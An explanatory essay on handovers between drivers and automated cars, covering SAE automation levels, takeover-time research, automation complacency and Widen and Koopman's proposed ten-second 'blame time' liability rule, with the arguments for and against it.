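# Blame time and active attention management in handing control between drivers and automated vehicles

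## How driving is shared between a person and an automated system

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed for long stretches of road, but nearly all of them still need someone in the driver's seat who can take the controls, so control changes hands during a trip. Handing control back to the person is harder than handing it to the car, because someone who has not been driving needs time to work out what the traffic is doing before they can drive safely. Two ideas deal with that difficulty. *Blame time* is the interval after a car's request to take over during which the driver cannot fairly be held responsible for a crash. *Active attention management* means designing the car to keep a supervising person attentive and to restrict the automation when their attention fails.

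### One motorway trip at two levels

Engineers and lawmakers usually describe the division of work with six levels, from 0 (the person does all the driving) to 5 (the car can drive itself wherever a person could). The definitions come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering society SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. Handing control back to the person is mainly a problem at Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 4 and 5, the car must be able to bring itself to a stable stop whenever it cannot continue, so nobody has to take over.

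Take an hour's trip on a German motorway: fast traffic at first, then a jam, then roadworks that close a lane.

In a Level 2 car, the automation steers and controls speed while the person watches the road. BMW's motorway assistant does this with the driver's hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Business Motoring's *Mercedes-Benz starts hands-free motorway driving rollout* describes a similar Mercedes system that changes lanes without waiting for the driver to confirm. The American version, due in spring 2027, will also overtake, merge and take exits, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

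For most of the hour the person may have nothing to do with their hands or feet, but they still cannot read. Under SAE International's definition, a Level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some of the events on the road, and the driver has to handle the rest. At the roadworks the car might slow down or carry on towards the cones, and the definition does not require it to give a warning first, so the person has to see the closed lane and act. A person in this role is a *supervising driver*. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, writes in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that a supervisor must step in when needed even if the vehicle does not ask for help.

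A Level 3 car does all of the driving, including watching the road, but only within the conditions its maker designed it for (engineers call these its operational design domain). BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, worked only on approved stretches of German motorway, in slow traffic, at up to 60 km/h. On this trip the person would drive the fast section, or supervise a Level 2 system through it, and could switch to Level 3 once the jam began and then answer messages or watch something. The car would have to detect that the roadworks are outside its operational design domain, issue a takeover request in good time, and keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards.

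The user of a Level 3 system must still be what SAE International calls *receptive*. The user should notice the car's request to take over without having to monitor for it, just as people notice a telephone ringing without monitoring the telephone. The user must also respond to failures that anyone would feel, such as a burst front tyre that pulls the car hard to the left, even if the car makes no request. SAE International does not expect the user to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror.

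These levels describe what the maker intends the person and the system to do, not what people actually do or how well the car drives. A driver who stops watching the road in a Level 2 car is still the driver and keeps all of a driver's responsibility. Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a car could cross a continent without intervention and still count as Level 2 if its maker meant a person to supervise.

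For now, supervision is much the more common arrangement. Mercedes-Benz left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the updated S-Class, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). BMW did the same with the updated 7 Series, citing weak demand, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). The industry still seems to be pursuing Level 3, however. General Motors plans a system for 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road, according to Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Chinese automaker begins real-world Level 3 autonomous driving tests* reports that Stelato, a Chinese maker, has begun road tests at up to 120 km/h. At that speed on an open motorway, a ten-second handover takes up about 330 metres of road, compared with 170 metres at 60 km/h in a traffic jam.

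### A takeover, step by step

Return to the Level 3 car as it nears the roadworks. A takeover runs roughly like this:

1. The system reaches a limit. Mercedes-Benz lists several for Drive Pilot in its S-Class manual, among them roadworks, tunnels, rain, darkness, an accident ahead and an approaching siren.
2. The system issues a *takeover request*, by sound, light, vibration or some mixture of these. SAE International's term is "request to intervene", and United Nations rules call it a transition demand. The car goes on driving and may slow down.
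3. The person looks up and puts down whatever they were holding.
4. They work out the traffic: which lane is closing, who is alongside, how fast the queue is moving.
5. They act, by steering or using a pedal.
6. They stabilise the car, settling it in a lane at a sensible speed.

If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, an automated stop or pull-over. According to Mercedes-Benz, Drive Pilot gives increasingly urgent prompts and then brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on. Good Morning America reported that the driver has ten seconds to respond before the car stops in its current lane and activates its emergency call system. Stopping in a live motorway lane is not safe, though it is safer than leaving the car with nobody driving. Level 3 does not guarantee a good stopping place. SAE International allows for a system that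 can pull onto a clear hard shoulder where there is one but has no equivalent where there is none.

Researchers measure two intervals on this timeline. *Takeover time* runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. *Time budget* runs from the request until the system stops driving or the car reaches the hazard. Suppose the car is travelling at 54 km/h, or 15 metres a second, and issues its request 150 metres before the cones. At constant speed, the time budget is ten seconds. If the driver begins to steer after three seconds, that is the takeover time, and seven seconds, or 105 metres, remain to change lanes.

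Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles on the subject, write the relation as

*time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer*

The buffer is a margin that the designer chooses before the takeover request. The designer therefore has to predict the driver's takeover time, which varies a great deal from person to person.

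Published takeover times need careful comparison because researchers end the measurement at different events. Some end it when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues reject this because getting hands to the wheel is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time in very different situations. They use the first conscious input, which experimenters usually detect as a steering movement of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed past a tenth of its travel. Definitions of "time budget" also vary. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, start it at the onset of the dangerous event instead of at the takeover request, which gives a longer figure whenever the system is slow to react.

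Even on the stricter definition, takeover time ends at step 5, whether or not the driver has completed step 4. A person can brake hard at two seconds because an alarm is sounding and still not know what is in the next lane. Koopman estimates that a mentally absent supervisor needs tens of seconds to regain awareness of the situation, far longer than it takes to move a foot to the brake. This is a reason to be wary of any rule that treats the first touch of the controls as proof that the person is driving again.

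At Level 2, the automation can make a mistake without issuing a takeover request, so no signal marks when to start counting the time. Whether the person acts in time then depends on whether they were watching.

### Why people monitor automation poorly

Psychologists have known since about 1950 that people are bad at watching for rare events. In the best-known experiments, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. The task was dull rather than difficult, and practice and good intentions did not solve the problem. Koopman makes the same point about trained operators and applies it to supervising a car.

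Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task partly because they think people are unreliable, but still leave people to catch the machine's failures and do the parts that could not be automated. Those parts are often the hardest. Operators also get less practice, so their skills fade as the remaining work demands more skill. Koopman applies this to driving and concludes that the better the automation is, the worse people become at supervising it.

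*Automation complacency* is the decline in a person's monitoring as they come to expect the automation to work. Koopman gives the hypothetical example of a car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the person will keep a foot near the brake or switch the feature off. If it stops at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. Reliability alone will not solve the problem, because it makes failures rarer but also makes each one more likely to go uncorrected.

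The complacency is also selective. Koopman argues that drivers learn which features of their own car to distrust, so someone whose car handles exit ramps badly will stay alert at exits and relax at traffic lights. A bold warning in the manual will do little to counter months of contrary experience.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe another effect among safety drivers, the people companies employ to watch over test vehicles. Engineers fix the faults that safety drivers catch, so over time the remaining faults tend to be the ones people find hard to spot. The safety driver's job therefore gets harder as the car improves, even if their attention never slips.

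Inattention may not be the whole explanation. Bloomfield and colleagues also discuss *automation bias*, in which people do worse with an automated aid than without one. They cite a case study from medical computing in which operators remained prone to such errors even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the technology. If drivers behave the same way, a car that kept its driver's eyes on the road would solve only part of the problem.

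People supervising automation do catch its errors, particularly errors they expect and have practised correcting. But "the driver should have been paying attention" is a weak basis for a safety design, because drivers become less attentive during long, uneventful stretches of good automation.

### The legal terms

Courts still have to decide who pays after a crash, and they do so mostly using four concepts. A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, and every driver owes one to other road users. *Negligence* is causing harm by failing to take that care. Courts judge it against what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. *Contributory negligence* is carelessness by the injured person that helped to cause their own injury. Under the traditional rule, which a few American states keep, it defeats the claim entirely. *Comparative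 fault* instead divides the loss by share of blame, so someone 30 per cent at fault recovers 70 per cent of their damages, though many states refuse any recovery once the claimant's share reaches about half.

Suppose a Level 3 car hits a road worker four seconds after a takeover request. If the worker sues the driver, the court must decide whether a reasonably careful person, lawfully looking at a phone until the request came, could have looked up, understood the scene and braked in that time. If the driver is also hurt and sues the manufacturer, the manufacturer will argue that the driver was slow and should bear some or all of the loss. The automation itself cannot be a defendant because, as Koopman notes, a computer is not a legal person and has no established duty of care towards other road users. As a result, people tend to blame the nearest human. Koopman objects that some systems put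 people in positions where a mistake is inevitable, and that any responsibility placed on them has to allow for the limits of human performance.

Designers of these cars and lawmakers must therefore decide when responsibility passes to the person and how the car should keep that person fit to take it. At Level 3, the law can set the transfer at a fixed time after the takeover request, and the law professor William Widen and Koopman have proposed ten seconds. At Level 2, the car may make no request, and the outcome depends largely on the supervising driver's state when the automation fails.

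## Blame time and the argument for it

Widen and Koopman's ten seconds is a legal cut-off and does not measure how quickly people start driving again. If the car crashes before the cut-off, a court could not fault the person for failing to take over. If it crashes afterwards, a court could find fault but would not have to.

### What blame time measures

Blame time is the period after a takeover request during which nobody can hold the driver responsible for a crash. The law fixes when it ends. The term also has a moral sense, meaning the period during which blaming the driver would be unfair, whether or not a statute forbids it. A legislature would presumably try to set the legal period close to the fair one. Koopman calls the legal version a "safe harbor".

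Blame time, takeover time and time budget all start at the same moment, so they are easy to confuse, but they end at different points and different people control them.

| Interval | Ends when | What decides its length |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | the driver first deliberately steers or uses a pedal | the driver and the traffic situation |
| Time budget | the system stops driving or the car reaches the hazard | the manufacturer's design and the road ahead |
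| Blame time | the legal period runs out | a legislature, or a court if there is no statute |

Physical control passes at the instant the system stops steering, either because the driver has overridden it or because it has switched itself off. Responsibility does not have to pass at the same time. In the earlier example, the car issues its request ten seconds before the cones, and the driver begins to steer three seconds later. If the blame time is ten seconds and runs in full, the driver would steer for seven seconds before becoming fully answerable for what happens. The argument for this delay is that a person can have their hands on the wheel well before they know what is in the next lane.

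The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. Suppose the system stops driving after six seconds and the driver has not responded. For the next four seconds nobody is driving, and the driver is still protected from blame. If the manufacturer is liable for those four seconds, it has a strong reason to build a car that can keep itself safe for at least ten seconds after any request to take over. A liability rule like this therefore works as an indirect design requirement, even though it contains no engineering standard.

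### Widen and Koopman's proposal

Koopman and Widen, who teaches law at the University of Miami, developed the proposal in three law-review papers. Koopman (2023) summarises them in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*. One paper creates a party that can be negligent, another sets out when responsibility moves between that party and the person, and the last turns both into statutory language.

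*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, defines the new party, the *computer driver*, as a computer that exerts sustained control over a vehicle's steering, and probably over other things such as speed. It is a legal fiction, since a computer has no money and cannot go to prison, and the manufacturer answers for its negligence. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), which contains the model statute, Widen and Koopman propose that a court or jury compare the computer driver's behaviour with the care they would expect of an attentive, unimpaired person in similar circumstances. The benchmark is a reasonable driver rather than an average one, which matters because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

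The legal fiction that a computer driver can be negligent changes what an injured person has to prove. Today, someone seeking damages from the manufacturer usually has to bring a product liability claim and show that the car was defective. With automated driving, that could require experts to examine the software. Under the fiction, the injured person can instead show, for example, that the car ran a red light, as they would against a human driver. Koopman wants to keep product liability as a last resort.

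In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), Widen and Koopman divide driving into four operational modes:

- *Testing*, in which a person oversees a vehicle still under development.
- *Autonomous*, in which the computer drives and no person has to watch.
- *Supervisory*, in which the computer drives and a person watches over it.
- *Conventional*, in which the person drives.

An SAE level describes what the maker designed a feature to do, while a mode describes what is happening at a given moment. One car can therefore pass through several modes in a trip. In the earlier motorway example, the person might drive onto the motorway, supervise the car on the fast section and stop watching once the Level 3 system takes over in the jam.

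Steering separates conventional driving from the other modes. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Koopman gives a rough test. If you could take your hands off the wheel for about five seconds, even on a curve, and the car would hold its lane, the computer is driving and you are supervising. He concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. A lane-keeping aid that only bounces the car back from the lane markings does not pass the test.

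The blame-time rule governs the handover of control back to the driver. For a set part of the takeover period, Widen and Koopman's model statute would bar any finding of contributory negligence or comparative fault against the driver "as a matter of law". The question would therefore not go to the jury, and the judge would have to reject a manufacturer's argument that a particular driver was unusually slow, however good the evidence.

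The ten-second figure appears in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, which reports Koopman's explanation of the proposal. While the computer driver is steering, it has the duty of care. The duty can return to the person after a takeover request, but only once the person has had a ten-second safe harbor in which to regain control. (Koopman applies the same ten seconds when a driver ignores warnings from the driver monitoring system.)

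The formulation based on contributory negligence and comparative fault mainly concerns a driver who is hurt and wants compensation, and it would stop the manufacturer from reducing that compensation. Koopman's version also covers claims against the driver. If the duty of care has not yet returned to the driver, an injured road worker cannot successfully sue the driver for failing to take over.

Protecting the driver does not make the manufacturer pay for every crash during those ten seconds. The injured person would still have to show that the computer driver drove worse than a careful human would have. If a lorry's load falls in front of the car and no careful driver could have avoided it, neither the driver nor the manufacturer has been negligent, and the claim should be against whoever loaded the lorry.

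A civil rule might not protect the driver from prosecution either. Widen and Koopman's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (Jurist, 2023) discusses two American prosecutions over fatal crashes in which automation was steering. The safety driver of an Uber test vehicle in Arizona pleaded guilty to a felony, and a Tesla owner in California pleaded no contest to a homicide charge. Both were responsible for watching the road, whereas the user of a Level 3 car is not. But Widen and Koopman warn that a court could treat a Level 3 user the same way, because a manufacturer's description of its product does not determine criminal liability. They want legislatures to specify whether a grace period also applies in criminal cases.

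### One request and three drivers

In the earlier traffic jam example, a Level 3 car is travelling at 54 km/h while its driver lawfully watches a film. The car issues a takeover request at 0 seconds, and the assumed blame time is ten seconds.

**The car crashes 6 seconds after the takeover request, and the driver has not touched the controls.** The car has covered 90 metres and hits a barrier at the roadworks. The driver's injuries come to $200,000. Under the rule, the driver cannot be at fault for failing to take over, and so recovers the full amount if the computer driver was negligent. It probably was, since a careful person would have seen the roadworks and slowed down. Without the rule, a jury might decide that a quicker person would have braked, and assign the driver 30 per cent of the fault. The driver would then recover $140,000, or nothing in the few states that keep the traditional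 rule on contributory negligence.

The car crashes at 12 seconds, and the driver still has not touched the controls. Blame time ended two seconds earlier, so the driver now has a duty of care and a court can ask whether they breached it. A driver who ignored a loud alarm to see the end of a scene has a much weaker defence than one whose car gave a chime too faint to hear.

The manufacturer may also be at fault. At 12 seconds a car like Mercedes-Benz's would already be braking to a standstill, and it might be doing so badly. Koopman has taken two positions on this. Under the ten-second rule, the duty returns to the person at 10 seconds. But in a 2022 essay that appears alongside his *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), he argues that a Level 3 system must be wholly responsible for safety for as long as it is engaged, and that a manufacturer cannot "dump blame on the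 driver" who takes a long time to respond. The two positions are consistent if the end of blame time allows a court to find the driver at fault without releasing the manufacturer from responsibility for what the computer is still doing. A jury could then divide the fault. A legislature adopting the rule would be wise to state in the law that the manufacturer remains responsible, because a manufacturer would otherwise argue that its duty ended at 10 seconds.

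Suppose the driver grabs the wheel at 4 seconds and the car crashes at 6. Control has clearly passed to the driver, but it is harder to say whether responsibility has. Koopman says the computer driver has the duty while it is steering, which suggests that the duty passes at 4 seconds, when the computer stops steering. But he also says the person has ten seconds to regain control before the duty returns, which suggests that it passes at 10.

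Ending the protection when drivers first touch the controls would perversely give those who knew the rule a reason not to intervene. A driver who tried to help at 4 seconds and clipped the barrier could be liable, while one who kept watching a film and let the car hit the barrier could not.

Letting the protection run to 10 seconds regardless also has a drawback, because it would cover a driver who grabbed the wheel, accelerated to get round the queue and hit a road worker. The best answer seems to be to protect the driver for the full 10 seconds from blame for reacting slowly or making an honest mistake while regaining control, but to leave them liable for anything reckless they choose to do. Courts would then have to decide what counts as reckless, which would make the rule less simple, but only in cases where the driver did something unusual.

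### When the car asks too late

Widen and Koopman raise a harder case in Jurist. The car may already have put the driver in an "untenable or unrecoverable position" when it asks the driver to take over. They ask whether a reasonable driver will sometimes be unable to take control even within ten seconds, but leave the question open.

Some late requests are easy to deal with. Suppose a car doing 60 km/h detects a stationary lorry only 25 metres ahead and then issues its request. At that speed it will hit the lorry in a second and a half. Hard braking takes about 17 metres on a dry road, so a driver who was watching a film would have to start braking in less than half a second, which nobody can do. The crash falls well inside the ten seconds, so the driver is protected.

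The difficult case is a crash that happens after blame time has run out but was already unavoidable when blame time began. Suppose the car stops dead in a live lane just beyond the crest of a hill, with a barrier on one side and fast traffic on the other, and issues a takeover request. The driver looks up, understands the situation after eight seconds and sees no gap to pull into. Thirteen seconds after the request, a lorry comes over the crest and hits the car.

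Blame time is a minimum period of protection, so its end should not automatically make the driver responsible. If it did, the result here would be absurd. Once blame time ends, ordinary negligence law applies again, and the court has to consider what a reasonably careful person could have done in the driver's position, which in this case is nothing. The computer driver's earlier negligence also still counts as a cause of the crash. A human driver who parked in a live lane and then handed the keys to a passenger would not escape liability just because the lorry arrived after the handover, and it is hard to see why a manufacturer should.

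A jury that hears "the driver had ten seconds, and the crash happened at thirteen" may still treat the last three seconds as the driver's failure. A legislature could guard against this by adding that the protection lasts ten seconds or until a reasonable driver could have regained safe control, whichever is later. That would bring the rule closer to Koopman's engineering view that a car has to keep itself safe until the driver has had time to re-engage, whether that takes 10 seconds, 30 seconds or occasionally longer. He wrote this about advanced Level 2 systems, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a driver whom the car has allowed to look away. The change would also lead to more litigation about individual drivers, which the fixed number was meant to avoid.

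### The argument for a protected interval

The case for blame time rests on four premises:

1. It is fair to blame someone for failing to prevent a crash only if they were able to prevent it.
2. Someone who has properly stopped watching the road needs time before they are able to drive safely again.
3. The manufacturer decides, through its design, when the car issues a takeover request.
4. Without a rule, a late request moves blame from the manufacturer to the driver.

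If all four are true, the law should protect the driver for some period after the request, and the period should not depend on how the manufacturer designed the car.

Few people dispute that blame requires the ability to act, but some drivers will be able to act well before ten seconds are up. A driver who sees the barrier at 3 seconds, has a clear lane beside them and does nothing could have prevented the crash, but the rule still protects them from blame. The rule might also encourage people to finish a message before looking up. In experiments, drivers given more time to take over tend to respond later, though they also tend to take over better.

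This objection has some force, but a driver who is free from liability can still be injured in the crash. It seems unlikely that many people would ignore a danger they could see because they could not be sued. Drivers are more likely to respond slowly when they do not yet see any danger, and the threat of a lawsuit would probably not make them much quicker then. The protection also lasts only ten seconds, and a driver who habitually ignores requests will sooner or later exceed that limit.

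It is much easier to show that people need some time than that they need ten seconds. By Koopman's own estimate, a supervisor who has tuned out needs tens of seconds, while an alert person facing a simple hazard may need only two or three. Any single number will therefore protect some drivers who deserve blame and expose others who do not. It also means that a small difference in timing can decide the whole claim. Suppose a jury would put 60 per cent of the fault on a slow driver. In a state that refuses recovery to claimants who are mostly at fault, the driver would recover the full $200,000 claim if the crash happened at 9.9 seconds and nothing if it happened at 10.1.

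Lawmakers accept sharp cutoffs like this elsewhere. A driver just over the legal alcohol limit may be no more dangerous than one just under it, but a limit that the police can measure is easier to enforce than a general ban on driving while too drunk. A ten-second rule is also easier to apply, because the court can take the times of the request and the impact from the car's records and doesn't have to reconstruct what the driver knew at each moment. Widen and Koopman's figure is not arbitrary, since United Nations rules use the same period for one type of Level 3 system. These points show that the law can reasonably set a fixed period, but not that ten seconds is the right one. Its length should depend on evidence about how long drivers need.

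A rule that depends on two times needs a trustworthy record of both, but the manufacturer, which is the likely defendant, usually holds that record. Koopman testified to Congress that companies should have a duty to collect data on any serious event if the computer driver was active at any point in the 30 seconds before it, which would partly address this problem.

**The manufacturer's control over timing.** A manufacturer influences how much notice drivers get by choosing the roads, speeds and weather in which its system will operate, how far ahead the sensors can detect hazards, and what the car does while it waits for the driver to respond. It cannot control the timing in every case, since no designer could give ten seconds' notice of a deer jumping out or a tyre bursting. Koopman notes that Level 3 systems for traffic jams deal with the problem mainly by going slowly enough to stop before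 hitting anything. A manufacturer that wants its system to work at 120 km/h has chosen a harder problem. Koopman also thinks that getting the automation to recognise situations it cannot handle is part of the most difficult problem in the field, so late requests will probably not disappear as the technology improves.

The rule is also less harsh on manufacturers than this objection implies. If a careful human driver would have hit the deer too, the computer driver was not negligent, and the manufacturer owes nothing under Widen and Koopman's scheme.

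A fixed period could, however, tempt a manufacturer to make its cars issue requests too readily. Every request starts the ten seconds, so if a car issued one at each faint lane marking, the period would often be running or already over before anything went wrong. Some of these extra requests would be welcome, since early requests are safer than late ones, but too many would teach drivers to ignore them. A ten-second rule alone would not prevent needless requests, though a court could treat them as negligence by the computer driver.

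**Late requests and misplaced blame.** The best-known evidence that automation can disengage at the last moment comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In June 2022 it reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact. A car at 110 km/h travels about 30 metres in one second.

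This finding shows that whether the automation was on at the moment of impact is a bad test of responsibility. A court that used this test for a Level 3 car would blame a driver who had received control less than a second earlier. Koopman's 30-second period for data collection would include such crashes, and a ten-second blame time would protect the driver in them. The finding does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could say it was not in use. A system may disengage because the driver has finally braked or grabbed the wheel, or because it has just detected a collision that it can no longer avoid. The disengagement also did not change who was legally driving, since the person had to supervise Autopilot throughout.

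People also seem inclined to blame the driver even when the driver had little chance of avoiding the crash. The British Psychological Society describes an online study of crashes involving partially automated cars, by Niek Beckers of Delft University of Technology and colleagues. Participants put most of the blame on the drivers, although the researchers argue that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided the crashes. Jurors may hear weeks of evidence that online participants do not, but they come from the same public, and a manufacturer's lawyers would have good reason to encourage them to blame the driver.

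The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. The human operator absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Koopman uses the idea often. He told Congress in 2023 that one company was telling customers they could play video games on the dashboard of a forthcoming car, but would not commit to being responsible if it crashed while they played.

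### Whether tort law needs a special rule

Someone could accept all of this and still think legislators should leave the matter to the courts. Courts have adapted negligence law to new machines before, and American courts already make some allowance for people who react badly in a sudden emergency they did not create. A judge could extend that allowance to a driver who looks up from a film to find a barrier ahead.

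Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defended this general position in testimony to a Missouri Senate committee, published as *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The bill before the committee would have assigned liability for autonomous vehicles, covering both product defects and negligent operation. Reason Foundation argued that the common law can probably adapt to automated driving and that nobody has shown existing standards to be inadequate. If litigation reveals specific gaps, lawmakers can fill them then. It added that dozens of states have authorised automated vehicles without special liability rules, partly because lawmakers feared such rules would create uncertainty and slow deployment.

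It also borrowed a distinction from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who advises reformers to decide whether their concern is liability exposure (how much someone might have to pay) or liability uncertainty (not knowing who will have to pay). Blame time makes the outcome more predictable and moves some costs from drivers to manufacturers. Its supporters should admit that they want to shift costs as well as reduce uncertainty.

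The Reason Foundation's testimony cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo, covering 25.3 million driverless miles, which found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo's cars do not ask a passenger to take the wheel, so even a perfect safety record would not show who should pay when a Level 3 car makes a late takeover request.

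Widen and Koopman mainly reply that waiting for the courts would be slow and would produce different answers in different states, because the technology is complicated and each court would have to work through it from scratch. They illustrate the point in Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*. When the host asks who is responsible inside an autonomous vehicle, Koopman asks which state the car is in. Widen mentions a proposal in Washington State that would make the automated driving system itself the driver, and says it is hard to know how a court would treat that.

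Cost is another problem. In Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, a podcast interview, Koopman says that few lawyers will pay to run a product defect case over a one-off crash unless the loss is somewhere above $1 million to $10 million. He also argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that developers have a strong incentive to avoid negligence claims and steer everything into product liability. If he is right, an ordinary takeover crash, such as one that wrecks a car and breaks someone's arm, will rarely produce the judgments through which the common law is meant to evolve. The injured person will sue the driver or settle with the driver's insurer because that is cheaper, and no court will examine the timing of the takeover request.

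This is a prediction about how courts and lawyers will behave, and Reason Foundation is right that its supporters cannot yet cite many cases that went wrong. But the lack of such cases is weak evidence that the law works, because there are so few Level 3 cars on American roads. Widen and Koopman also propose less change than the phrase "special liability rules" suggests. Their scheme keeps negligence, comparative fault and the jury, and adds a party for those rules to apply to.

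A legislature could adopt blame time without the rest of the scheme. It could enact a short rule that protects a Level 3 driver for a fixed period after a takeover request, and leave product liability and the computer driver for later. Manufacturers might welcome such a rule because, as Widen and Koopman point out in Jurist, it is hard to sell a car that lets its owner read a book if the owner could be prosecuted for whatever the car does in the meantime.

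## How long drivers need to take back control

The right length for a blame time depends on how long drivers need to take back control after a takeover request. In most experiments, drivers first steer or brake after two to four seconds on average. But some take more than ten seconds, and many act before they know what the traffic around them is doing. A ten-second blame time therefore gives a typical driver ample time to react, though it leaves little margin if the law is meant to let slow drivers regain full awareness.

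### How much takeover times vary

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found no agreed takeover time that would suit every situation. The widest comparison they cite, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, pooled 520 takeover cases from 129 studies. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. Most of the averages were short but some were much longer, so designing for the mean would give many drivers too little time.

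Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) studied 26 drivers in a simulator under non-emergency conditions. The drivers chose when to resume control after the request, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They were slower if they had been reading a magazine. Wang and Zhou note in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) that Eriksson and Stanton argued for publishing the whole spread of times instead of a single average. The slowest driver may not have needed 25.7 seconds, since there was no penalty for waiting. But people may well delay in the same way when a Level 3 car nears the end of its permitted stretch of motorway and the road ahead looks clear.

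Liang and colleagues list 23 factors that affect takeover time. Some, such as dense traffic, make the task harder, while others, such as fatigue, make the driver less able to do it. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with no other task took over in an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Tanshi and Söffker (2024) summarize work by Zhang and colleagues in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had done it before, and when the request used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. People were slower if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road.

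Studies disagree on whether older drivers take longer to regain control. Li and colleagues (2018) measured averages of 3.61 seconds for younger drivers and 4.33 seconds for older ones, all of whom had been reading, whereas Körber and colleagues found no significant difference. Even in Li's experiment, the age groups differed by only 0.7 seconds, while the standard deviation within each group was about 1.8 seconds, so a law that gave older drivers a longer interval would still set it too long or too short for many people.

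### Drivers act before they understand the traffic

Takeover time does not show whether the driver understands the traffic. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured how long people need to gain that understanding. Thirty-four participants watched traffic videos lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each video, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each car's speed relative to their own. They judged the number of cars more accurately after longer videos, but the improvement levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds.

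These participants were already looking at the screen when the clip began. They had no phone to put down and no car to steer, so a real driver might need longer. But a driver does not need to locate every nearby car correctly to brake safely.

In a second experiment, Lu asked 32 people to decide at the end of each clip whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or leave the automation in charge. Some clips showed the car ahead slowing to a stop. After watching for nine seconds, participants chose correctly in only 75 per cent of the hazardous scenes. In the one-second clips, the hazard in front kept them from checking the rear-view mirror, a dangerous omission before changing lanes.

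Drivers also need time to regain steady control of the car. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues gave 16 drivers in a simulator either 5 or 50 seconds' notice before the car handed over control. The drivers could not take over early, which let the researchers isolate the effect of the notice. Drivers who had not been playing a game took up to 25 seconds of manual driving to settle their position in the lane after the short notice, but settled within about 10 seconds after the long notice. With the long notice, they also adapted sooner to the clearing traffic jam, averaging 63.9 mph over the first minute, compared with 60.7 mph after the short notice.

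Drivers who had been playing a game on a tablet did not show the same unsteadiness. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept them alert, or that the other drivers were turning the wheel to try to switch off the automation. The 25-second figure is rough because the study had only 16 participants and mixed results. Pampel and colleagues cite an experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014) in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to stabilise. Koopman estimates that a mentally absent supervisor needs tens of seconds, which is longer than Lu's result for understanding traffic but consistent with these results for steady driving.

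Wang and Zhou found a similar lag on real roads. They analysed recordings of people's everyday driving with Level 2 systems, including 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Their main measure was *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of these takeovers, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the switch-off was below the lowest in the five seconds before.

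The reason is partly mechanical. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the car is closing at 6 metres a second, so the time to collision is five seconds. Wang and Zhou show that this figure begins to rise only when the following car is slowing more sharply than the car ahead by at least

*closing speed² ÷ gap* = 36 ÷ 30 = 1.2 metres per second, per second.

When a driver makes a first input by pressing the brake lightly, the danger is still growing. In takeovers with braking, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that drivers had resolved about three-quarters of the closing conflicts within five seconds.

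These recordings cannot be used to measure takeover time, because many of the drivers stepped in without any request and Wang and Zhou timed events from the switch-off. They also do not prove that the drivers did worse than the automation would have done. They suggest that a court should look at what happened for several seconds after the driver touched the controls. The court would also need separate times for the driver's first input and the switch-off, because in 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off, though usually by only a fraction of a second.

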